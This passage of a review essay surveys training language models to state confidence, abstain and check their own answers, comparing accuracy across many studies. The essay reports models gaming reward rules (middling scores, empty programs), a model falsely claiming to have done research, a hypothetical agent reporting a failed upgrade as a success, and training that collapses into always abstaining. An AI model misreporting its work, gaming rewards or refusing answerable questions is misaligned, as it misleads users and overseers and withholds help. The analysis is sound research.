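On the other tests, Qwen3-8B scored 51.4% before any of this training, 47.2% after correctness-only training on math, and 51.0% after training with the calibration reward. For Llama-8B the figures were 46.0%, 40.5% and 42.1%. The two gains over correctness-only training therefore came from losing less existing ability, not from learning anything new. A laboratory that would otherwise have used correctness-only training still gets a model that scores higher on these tests.

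Most of the 6.2-point loss comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the larger Cohere model dropped from 59.9% to 42.8%. The smaller model didn't drop, and Finlay and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Ma and colleagues argue that improving accuracy and improving calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. Suppose a model is too confident on average, but still more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. One way to lower its average confidence is to produce high-confidence responses less often. Those responses are right more often than the others, so accuracy falls too. They prove that under these conditions, the direction of training that raises accuracy fastest points partly against the one that improves calibration fastest.

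Ma and colleagues' finding is consistent with Damani and colleagues' proof. The proof shows that the highest-reward behavior is both accurate and calibrated, while Ma and colleagues describe the training steps on the way there. The conflict between accuracy and calibration is also only partial. Unless the directions that improve each are exactly opposite, some step between them improves both.

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the calibration reward cut Qwen3-8B's score on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, from 40.0% to 32.8%. The competition has only 30 problems, so this is a drop of about two problems. On a programming test, the score fell from 32.0% to 26.7%.

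Much of the drop in accuracy came from asking the model to state its confidence. Across five math tests, the model trained only for correctness averaged 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence and 57.4% when it did. The model trained with the calibration reward averaged 56.5%.

Their solution is to reward the reasoning and answer only for accuracy, and the stated confidence only for calibration. The model then averaged 60.8% accuracy, about the same as the correctness-only model that stated no confidence, with a calibration error of 0.13. Without this separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error doubled to 0.26. The method protects accuracy by keeping honesty training away from the reasoning, but this also gives up most of the chance that honesty training will improve the reasoning.

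Lee and Lee take nearly the opposite approach and have the model judge its reasoning as well as its answer, stating a separate confidence in each. When the answer is right, training penalizes any gap between the two confidences. When the answer is wrong, training penalizes confidence in the reasoning. For Qwen2.5-7B, this recovered most of the math accuracy lost with the plain calibration reward, reaching 56.5% against 56.9% for correctness-only training. For Llama-8B, it recovered slightly more than half.

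Finlay and colleagues ask for confidence before the reasoning and again after the answer. They train the first number to match how often the model solves the problem over several attempts, and the second to match whether this particular answer is right:

| Training | 7B calibration error | 7B accuracy | 30B calibration error | 30B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.211 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 83.3% |
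| Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.092 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 82.6% |
| Confidence before and after | 0.028 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 81.7% |

Calibration improves with each row, while accuracy falls slightly. Many customers would gladly accept that trade, but the lost accuracy is still a small alignment tax.

Another result from Finlay and colleagues should make us careful about crediting honesty when accuracy does rise. One of the methods they compared asked for confidence only before the reasoning. The 30B model trained this way had a calibration error of 0.023 on math, but its confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.508 where 0.5 is chance. In effect, it gave its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. This model also had the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, with 62.1% against 57.4% for correctness-only training. Its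 confidence was no better than chance there either, so better self-knowledge is an unlikely reason for the gain.

### When the reward doesn't change the confidence

Sometimes the calibration reward has little effect on the confidence a model states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several attempts to train Qwen3-14B with a reward like Damani and colleagues'. In the longest run, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 training steps, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly, so more careful tuning might have worked. From the same starting point, they reached a calibration error of 0.03 by training the model to imitate examples instead.

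*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a likely cause. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the responses it produces. If it nearly always states a confidence above 0.9, training can rarely reward it for stating a lower one, such as 0.4.

Newer work also suggests that other rewards can replace the squared penalty. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards that depend on a model's confidence across many questions, at several levels of tolerated risk. With these rewards, removing the squared penalty made little difference and sometimes helped.

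### What trained confidence tracks

Even when training makes a model's confidence more accurate, the model may not have learned to notice its own mistakes. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained 10 small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They then tested the models on topics left out of the training.

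They compared each prediction with the model's accuracy, which is the probability it gave to the right option, and its consistency, which measures how concentrated its choices were. Consistency is 0 if the model is equally likely to pick any option and 1 if it always picks the same one, so a model that always picks the same wrong option has a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

Training appeared to raise the correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of this rise may come from a change in method, since the researchers asked the untrained models to state their confidence as a number but read the trained models' confidence from their internal activity.

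What the predictions tracked depended on the subject. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations were:

| Questions | Confidence and accuracy | Confidence and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones covered different specialties. When Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine, the models' confidence also switched to tracking how consistent their answers were. The researchers interpret this to mean that a model learns how often it is right on familiar subjects and relies on the consistency of its answers elsewhere.

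How often a model's repeated answers to a question agree is a reasonably good guide to whether they are right, because a competent model usually settles on right answers. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, use this to save money on labeling. They first train a model to predict how often its answers will agree, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. They then correct its predictions using about 1,000 questions with known answers. This gets about 98% of the way to the result of using all 560,000 labeled questions in their collection.

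A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. On many medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B reliably chose a wrong option, and even after training its stated confidence was far too high. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a false claim from its training text as firmly as a true one, so that nothing inside the model distinguishes the two.

Their experiment was limited to small models that answered without writing out any reasoning, and after training, the models could predict confidence but could no longer answer questions. Reasoning might expose some errors that an immediate answer wouldn't, but Damani and colleagues' models reasoned first and were still overconfident on unfamiliar tests. When the HotpotQA-trained model gave several conflicting answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

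Conflicting answers give a user some warning. But if a model gives the same wrong answer every time with high confidence, confidence-weighted voting will choose it too.

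## Training models to say "I don't know"

When a model states its confidence, the reader decides what to do with the answer. Abstention training has the model decide instead, by either answering or writing "I don't know." Abstaining never produces a right answer, so any rise in overall accuracy after this training must have another cause.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns this much on average:

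p − (1 − p) × λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when this amount is positive, which means p must be greater than λ/(1 + λ). A developer who wants the model to answer only above some threshold t can therefore set the penalty to:

λ = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points:

| Chance of being right | Average reward for answering | Reward for abstaining | Better choice |
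|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | 0 | Abstain |
| 80% | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | 0 | Answer |

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this Chow's threshold, after a 1970 paper. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to announce such penalties.

A model that follows the rule perfectly still gives up right answers. If it has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, abstaining avoids about 40 wrong answers but loses about 60 right ones. The rule also changes which improvements raise the score. At a threshold of 75%, raising the chance of a right answer from 30% to 60% adds nothing, because the model should abstain either way. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.4 points per question, four times as much as under correctness-only training.

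Telling a model about the penalty has little effect. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, although more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

### Teaching by example

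The first methods trained models to imitate examples of abstaining. R-Tuning, from 2024, finds training questions that a model can't answer, replaces their answers with "I don't know," and trains the model on the result. *Alignment for Honesty*, from the same year, takes a similar approach.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2026) re-ran R-Tuning for comparison, treating a question as unknown if the model failed it 256 times in a row. After training on factual questions, the model abstained on 91% of grade-school math problems and solved 2%, down from 83% before the training. It seems to have learned to say "I don't know" without learning when it should.

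### What abstention costs in right answers

TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three similar sets. In some experiments, the models could read documents retrieved for each question.

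With documents, Llama 3.1 8B had an average overall accuracy of 37.7% before training, 52.2% after correctness-only training and 44.4% after abstention training. Its wrong answers were 54.1%, 47.7% and 18.8%. Out of 100 questions, that is roughly:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 38 | 54 | 8 | 41% |
| Correctness-only training | 52 | 48 | 0 | 52% |
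| Abstention training | 44 | 19 | 37 | 70% |

Abstention training raised overall accuracy 6.7 points above the untrained model's, but left it 7.8 points below that of a model trained only for correctness on the same questions. The 6.7-point gain looks like a negative alignment tax, but practice at answering from documents probably explains it, since correctness-only training produced a gain more than twice as large.

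A customer might still prefer the model that abstains. It gives about 8 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the correctness-only model, but 29 fewer wrong ones. If a wrong answer harms the customer more than about a quarter as much as a right answer helps, the abstaining model is the better choice.

Llama with documents was also the only case in which accuracy rose at all. The table gives the change in overall accuracy from abstention training, in percentage points:

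| Model | Documents | Compared with prompting | Compared with correctness-only training | Wrong answers, correctness-only → abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | +6.7 | −7.8 | 47.7% → 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.1 | −5.7 | 63.3% → 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | −1.0 | −10.3 | 50.1% → 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | −4.1 | −10.0 | 70.6% → 12.9% |

The trained Llama model didn't abstain at random. On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method got right, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained only for correctness answered nearly all of them wrong.

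Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which moves the threshold. These are the results for Llama on CRAG, with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a wrong answer | None | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

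The first abstentions prevent many more wrong answers than right ones. Moving from no threshold to 25% loses 2.6 right answers per 100 questions and avoids 12.6 wrong ones. Moving from 50% to 75% loses 6.1 right answers and avoids only 3.6 wrong ones. This is expected, because a model is right more often than wrong on questions where its chance of being right is between 50% and 75%.

### Whether the model still knows the answers

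A model that abstains may have lost the ability to give the correct answer, or it may only have stopped giving it. One way to check is to tell the model to guess.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) ran this test on models they had trained with a binary retrieval-augmented reward. During training, a second model compares each response with web documents. The response earns 1 point if nothing in it contradicts the documents and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also earns 1 point, and a model could get a perfect score by never answering. To prevent this, the training also penalizes the model for drifting too far from its original behavior.

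The results for Qwen3-8B, before and after training, were:

| Test | Wrong answers | Accuracy when answering | Accuracy when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (factual questions) | 71.2% → 26.8% | 22.3% → 40.2% | 20.2% → 20.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 50.0% → 28.3% | 49.4% → 60.9% | 48.2% → 48.8% |

The model gave slightly fewer right answers when it was free to abstain, but it had kept the knowledge and gave the missing answers when told to guess. The loss was also small in longer texts. When the model wrote biographies, the average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

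The average score on ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions rose from 61.6 to 62.2 for this model and fell from 58.7 to 58.2 for a smaller one. However, Chen and colleagues stopped training whenever a score on any of these tests dropped by more than 10%, which ruled out large losses. They also didn't compare the model with one trained only to answer factual questions correctly. TruthRL made that comparison, and abstention training did worse.

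### Abstaining and trying again

Developers can also use abstentions to decide where to use more computing power. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Their method, reinforced hesitation, uses the threshold rule with penalties from 0 to 20 points.

With no penalty, the model solved about 84% of the puzzles and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1 point, it solved 77.5% on the first attempt and got fewer than 2% wrong. The researchers then asked this model again whenever it abstained. Because its output is partly random, a new attempt could follow a different line of reasoning. These retries raised its accuracy to 92.5%, above that of the model trained without a penalty. The method also beat majority voting while using less computation.

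Honest self-reports improve capability here because they show which puzzles need another try, information that a model that always answers doesn't provide. Like confidence-weighted voting, this approach requires extra attempts.

The gain was smaller on MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers trained several versions of a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, and passed each problem from the most cautious version to less cautious ones until one answered. This solved 90.0% of the problems with an average of 1.58 attempts, close to the result of voting over 16 answers. The version with no penalty solved 88.6% in a single attempt, so a laboratory would have to train and store several models to gain 1.4 percentage points.

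### Failing gracefully

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends abstention to any safe fallback, such as undoing a change or handing a task to another system. A success earns 1 point, a fallback earns c points and an error earns 0. If the model's chance of success is p, attempting the task earns p points on average, so it scores better than the fallback only when p is greater than c.

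For math problems, the fallback is "I don't know." The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with five values of c at once and added an instruction to each problem about how careful to be. On AIME problems, the model's error rate was 79.1% when it was told to always attempt an answer and 8.9% with the most cautious instruction (c = 0.8). Its success rate was only 3.1 points lower with the cautious instruction.

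That loss was at least one in seven of the model's right answers, because if 79.1% of the attempts were errors, at most 20.9% were successes. The model also still answered too often. At a threshold of 80%, more than 80% of its answers should have been right, but by these figures, at most two-thirds were. Even so, that is about three times its accuracy when it attempted every question.

In Minesweeper, the fallback reward improved success as well. A player uncovers squares on a grid, using numbers that show how many mines are next to each open square. Arora and colleagues had a version of Qwen3-4B play on a small board with six mines and a limit on the number of turns. Clearing the board was a success, hitting a mine was an error, and running out of turns safely was a fallback. On 500 new puzzles, the results were:

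| Fallback reward | Success | Error | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |

The agent trained with a fallback reward of 0.5 had a win rate 10 points higher than the agent trained only for success, and it made about a third as many errors. The share of fallbacks hardly changed, so it wasn't avoiding errors simply by giving up more often.

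Arora and colleagues hypothesize that learning a reliable fallback keeps the agent in safer positions, from which it can more easily win. The fallback reward would then be a form of reward shaping, extra reward that guides a learner toward the main goal. This hypothesis fits the timing of the errors, which became much more common late in the game for the agent with no fallback reward. When that agent was about to run out of turns, a risky move was its only chance of earning anything.

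The choice of puzzles may also have contributed to the gain. The study kept only boards that a player can clear without guessing. Avoiding mines and winning on these boards require the same careful deduction, so rewarding safety also teaches the agent to win. Hard math problems are different because writing "I don't know" doesn't bring a model closer to a solution. The gain was also uneven, with a slight loss at a reward of 0.25, and it comes from a single training run at each setting.

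The Minesweeper fallback probably doesn't count as honesty, because the agent never has to state that it is stuck. It can get the fallback reward by choosing the same open square until its turns run out, and even the agent with no fallback reward ended 15.6% of its games safely but unfinished. The experiment therefore shows that training an agent to be cautious can make it more capable, but it doesn't show the same for honesty. A cautious agent can still be dishonest. For example, a coding agent might safely restore a database it has broken, then tell its user that the upgrade succeeded.

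A model that has learned to report when it doesn't know an answer can still be untruthful in the rest of its response. Arora and colleagues published a transcript in which their model, working on a problem about coins, writes "Upon researching, I find" and states a supposed rule. This account of its work is false, because the model was only writing out its reasoning and hadn't researched anything. It then abstains, which is reasonable.

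### Why models collapse into always abstaining

Arora and colleagues trained the Minesweeper agent with a standard reinforcement learning method and a fallback reward of 0.5. The agent fell back in every game, so it had no successes and no errors. Several other teams have seen this kind of collapse.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trace its start to how training compares responses. A common method samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model answers a hard question wrongly six times and abstains twice. With −1 point for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, the average is −0.75, so training reinforces the abstentions.

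Early in training, many groups of eight responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and these groups push the model toward abstaining. If it eventually abstains in all eight, every reward equals the group's average, so training no longer favors any response. Gao and colleagues saw Llama 3.1 8B quickly reach 100% abstention when they trained it with TruthRL's reward and small batches.

This doesn't explain why a model would also stop answering questions it can handle. Che and colleagues prove that a model with a separate setting for each question would settle close to the threshold rule, but they point out that the model doesn't have separate settings. Questions share parameters, so pressure to abstain on hard ones can spread to easy ones.

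Developers often expect the penalty for drifting from the original model to prevent this, but Che and colleagues show why it can fail. Let P be the model's probability of answering, v the log-odds of answering, v₀ their value before training, and β the strength of the penalty. Training changes v in proportion to:

P(1 − P) × [p − (1 − p)λ − β(v − v₀)]

The first part of the bracket is the average reward for answering, and the last term pulls the model back toward its original behavior. Both are multiplied by P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. As the model stops answering, both the reward signal and the pull toward its original behavior disappear. Meanwhile, the overall average reward rises from a negative number toward zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

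The proof's assumptions hold for simplified models but not for ordinary language models. But in experiments on real language models, Che and colleagues found that within ten training steps the reward had made the models stop answering questions they could still solve.

In their theory, collapse requires that answering every question would lose points on average. In other words, the model's average accuracy must be below the threshold. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, didn't set out to test this, but their results on medical multiple-choice questions fit it well:

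| Model | Accuracy before training | Threshold | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B | 46.8% | 37.5% | 7% |
| Granite 2B | 46.8% | 50% | 78% |
| Granite 2B | 46.8% | 65% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.5% | 50% | 16% |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.5% | 65% | 41% |

The smaller model abstained on most questions once the threshold passed its accuracy. The larger model, whose accuracy stayed above the threshold, kept answering. The test had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough.

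A threshold above the model's accuracy doesn't always cause a lasting collapse into abstention. In the logic puzzles, a penalty of 10 points puts the threshold at 91%, well above the model's accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues saw the abstention rate on easy puzzles rise to 97% and then fall back to 10% as training continued. With a penalty of 20 points, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

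A bad grader can have the same effect as a high threshold. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based checker, their model answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and abstained on the rest. This was probably because the checker rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, so the model received too little reward for answering.

Training can also fail to teach a model to abstain. Granite 2B abstained on just 0.03% of math problems before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. After Jha and colleagues trained it with a small penalty for abstaining, it never abstained. Its accuracy rose from about 50% to 66%, but abstention can't have contributed to that gain.

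### Proposed cures

KARL bases the reward on the group of responses to a question. If at least one response is right, training treats the question as one the model can solve, and abstaining gets the same reward as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining earns a full point. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use a correctness-only reward, so the model learns to answer more questions before it learns when to abstain.

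On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B scored:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Correctness only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL avoided the collapse and recovered nearly 8 of the points lost with TruthRL's reward, but it still scored 13.6 points below correctness-only training. Part of the recovery comes from a lower threshold for answering. Suppose training samples eight responses and the other seven are all attempts to answer. Algebra shows that answering then earns more reward than abstaining once the chance of being right passes about 20%, compared with 50% under TruthRL's reward.

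The first stage can't rely on the correctness reward alone. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the model stopped abstaining and never started again in the second stage.

The evaluation also included grade-school math, which wasn't part of the training. Llama solved 86.1% of problems with KARL and 85.2% with correctness-only training, one of the few cases where abstention training scored higher. Qwen2.5 7B solved 90.4% with KARL and 91.4% with correctness-only training, so this is weak evidence of spillover.

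Arora and colleagues change what training maximizes. Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with:

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(chance of no error)

Because the logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero, even a tiny increase in the probability of a very rare success improves the score a lot. The model can therefore learn to stop always choosing the fallback, but only if training samples an occasional success to reinforce. In a maze task with a fallback reward of 0.8, the method collapsed with 16 or 32 attempts per update and worked with 64, so preventing collapse partly requires more computing power.

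The researchers also tried keeping the fallback reward below the model's current success rate. In math training, this kept the models from always abstaining, but both models tested eventually stopped abstaining almost entirely. The researchers argue that other methods that train abstention directly with standard reinforcement learning can also be fragile, including behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning, a 2026 method from Wu and colleagues.

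Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model always answers and states its confidence, and its reward is similar to the one in Damani and colleagues' method. After training, the developer hides any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. The model can't get stuck abstaining, because training never gives it that option. The same model can also serve a hospital that wants a 95% threshold and a quiz app that wants 30%. In Che and colleagues' experiments, this method improved accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered at the same time.

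Two other teams compared this approach with their own and got better results from training abstention directly. GracefulRL solved more math problems and made fewer errors than a model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward and a confidence threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues found that reinforced hesitation matched such a model when errors carried no penalty and outperformed it when they did.

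Two problems during training may explain why the confidence models fell behind. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, the larger model's accuracy on AIME peaked early and then declined while its confidence scores kept improving. The smaller model only gave confidences of 0, 0.1 or 0.2, which leaves a developer very few thresholds to choose from.

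## Training models to check their own answers

A model that checks its own answer gives a verdict, such as "this solution is wrong." Training a model to give verdicts could raise capability more than training it to abstain, because a model that detects a mistake may be able to fix it. The most direct test for spillover is to reward a model only for its verdicts and see whether it gets better at solving problems.

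### Rewarding only the verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, ran this test on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each of a batch of math problems.
2. A program compares the final answers with the known ones and labels each solution right or wrong.
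3. The researchers discard garbled solutions and problems the model never solves. They then draw a set that covers many problems and contains equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
4. The model reads each problem with a solution and judges whether the solution is right. It earns a reward if its verdict matches the label.

The balance of right and wrong solutions in part 3 prevents a model from earning a high reward by approving everything. If 80% of the solutions were right, that strategy would earn 80% of the reward.

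The researchers compared this verdict-only training with correctness-only training that ran for the same number of steps. The table gives average accuracy on six math tests and the average length of an answer in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write:

| Model | Accuracy, correctness-only | Accuracy, verdict-only | Tokens, correctness-only | Tokens, verdict-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
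| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained without any reward for solving problems solved about as many as models rewarded only for solving them. The 7B model trained without that reward did so with about a quarter of the tokens. Its score rose 3.8 points on MATH500, a subset of MATH, but fell from 18.1% to 11.7% on the 2025 AIME, a drop of about two problems.

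The equal number of steps also hides a difference in cost, since verdict-only training has to produce solutions before it can produce verdicts.

A bigger gap is that the main results omit the models' accuracy before training. The paper gives untrained scores only for the 1.5B model, in an experiment with majority voting. Averaged over four tests, that model scored about 23% before training, 23% after correctness-only training and 25% after verdict-only training. So verdict-only training helped this model, but the correctness-only training it beat had almost no effect.

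For the 7B model, we can look at what other teams measured. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, list a MATH500 score for the untrained model, and so do Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *VeriThinker*:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500 | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, from Pan and colleagues | 73.8% | Not reported |
| Untrained, from Chen, Ma and colleagues | 78.6% | 635 |
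| Correctness-only training | 70.9% | 2,437 |
| Verdict-only training | 74.7% | 783 |

The test conditions differed, so small gaps mean little. Verdict-only training seems to have left the model roughly where it started on this test, while correctness-only training seems to have made its answers much longer and no better. Much of the saving in tokens may therefore reflect the extra length that correctness-only training added. Both kinds of training probably helped on the harder 2024 AIME, where Pan and colleagues list scores of 10.0% for the untrained model, 16.3% after correctness-only training and 19.4% after verdict-only training.

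### Combining solving and judging

A laboratory doesn't have to choose between the two rewards. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried three ways of combining them:

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Both rewards in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Judging first, then solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

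The alternating schedule trains the model to solve problems for several steps, then to judge the solutions it has just written. It beat correctness-only training at every model size, and the 7B model's loss on the 2025 AIME almost disappeared. *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (2025) uses both rewards in every step. That approach did worse than alternating at every size.

Pan and colleagues have the model write a solution and a verdict in one response, and they reward the pair:

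| Solution | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Correct" | 1 |
| Right | "Incorrect" | 0.5 |
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 0.25 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | 0 |

A right solution always earns at least twice as much as a wrong one, so a model can't gain by giving up on the problem. But the reward favors claims of success. If a solution has a 40% chance of being right, calling it correct earns 0.4 points on average, while calling it incorrect earns 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35. The model therefore does better by calling a solution correct whenever its chance of being right is above one in three, even if the solution is probably wrong.

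Average accuracy on five math tests was 1.4 to 2.6 points higher than with correctness-only training. Roughly 40% to 60% of that gain came from a separate change, which periodically loosened the penalty for drifting from the original model. Without it, the gains were 1.6, 0.8 and 0.9 points for the 1.5B, 3B and 7B models. In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had already trained the same models to solve and judge in separate responses, which raised accuracy by 0.4, 1.0 and 1.2 points. A gain of about one point seems typical for small models doing math.

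### Why judging might help with solving

Chen, Wang and colleagues think a model trained on verdicts learns to catch errors while it is working on a solution. It can then fix real mistakes and skip pointless double-checking.

To test this, they collected the untrained 7B model's solutions to 1,545 problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cut the solutions short and inserted mistakes, and each model then continued from the altered text. The verdict-trained model reached the right answer significantly more often than the untrained one, while correctness-only training made little difference. This supports the explanation, although mistakes inserted by another model may be easier to spot than a model's own.

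Chen, Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that reason at length. They showed the models about 340,000 question-and-solution pairs and trained them to reply with a fixed sentence approving or rejecting the solution. The results on three math tests, compared with the same models before this training, were:

| Model | Accuracy | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.3% → 64.0% | −30% |
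| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.2% → 74.3% | −34% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% → 55.5% | −24% |

These models often write "Wait" when they begin to double-check their work. After the training, the 7B model was much less likely to write it following correct steps. When the researchers planted an error, such as 3 × 7 = 27, the probability rose by about 1%. A model trained to imitate short solutions wrote "Wait" less often in both cases and became less accurate. The verdict training seems to have made double-checking more selective, rather than just less frequent.

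Verdicts can also improve accuracy after training. Chen, Wang and colleagues had the 1.5B model solve each problem many times, judge its own solutions, and combine those verdicts with a majority vote. The table shows how many percentage points the verdicts added to plain voting:

| Training | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −3.6 |
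| Correctness-only | 0.0 | −1.2 | +0.2 | −2.2 |
| Verdict-only | +3.4 | +1.2 | +1.4 | 0.0 |

The model's verdicts on its own answers helped on three of the four tests after verdict training, but were useless or harmful without it. The gain on AIME was a single problem.

### Larger models and other subjects

Chen, Wang and colleagues didn't test models above 7 billion parameters or subjects other than math. Duo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeRLVR*, did both. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on math alone, and also tested it on science, coding, logic, general knowledge and following instructions:

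| Training | Math | Other tasks | Tokens per math answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 74.5% | 22,600 |
| Correctness-only | 76.1% | 73.7% | 23,400 |
| Verdict-only | 75.9% | 77.8% | 22,400 |
| Judging first, then solving | 79.8% | 78.1% | 14,800 |

This is stronger evidence of spillover than the original experiment, because it includes the starting model. Verdict-only training improved math about as much as correctness-only training, in 145 steps instead of 250. It also raised scores on the other tasks by 3.3 points, while correctness-only training lowered them by 0.8. Judging first and then solving beat correctness-only training by 3.7 points in math with the same 250 steps.

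However, verdicts alone didn't shorten the math answers, so that part of the earlier result didn't carry over. Half of the candidate solutions came from a different model, MiMo-7B, so the experiment tests learning to judge answers in general, and some of the gain may come from reading another model's work. Nearly all of these studies use Qwen models, and Duo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can raise accuracy even with spurious rewards.

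*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a model on programming problems, controlling for the amount of text the model generated in training. Correctness-only training used eight attempts per problem. Joint training used four attempts and four comparisons, in which the model scored two of its own programs side by side. The jointly trained model did 2.9 and 2.7 points better on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 8.7 points better on CodeContests. When the model scored one program at a time, which is closer to an ordinary self-report, its CodeContests result was about 6 points lower than with pairs.

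Singh and colleagues also describe two ways that joint training can go wrong. A model can learn to give every program a middling score, which avoids large errors but isn't useful. It can also learn to write empty programs, because they are easy to judge. To prevent these problems, the researchers trained only on pairs with at least one working program, and they rewarded a score only if it fell within 0.2 of the truth on a scale from 0 to 1.

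The second fix isn't a proper scoring rule, because it discourages the model from reporting its uncertainty honestly. A model that thinks a program has a 60% chance of working gets no reward for a score of 0.6 and does best by claiming near-certainty. The rule may still train the model to judge code well.

A right-or-wrong verdict also gives a model little help in repairing a solution. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had one copy of Qwen3-8B solve problems while another criticized the solutions, for up to 20 rounds of revision. Training the critic solely to give correct verdicts helped only slightly on hard math problems.

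They got much better results by training the critic to locate the flaw. A model that can't find an error unaided can often find it by comparing the attempt with a reference solution. So they let the model write criticism with the reference in view, then trained it to produce the same criticism without the reference. They also tried this on science problems that the model almost never solved or rarely solved:

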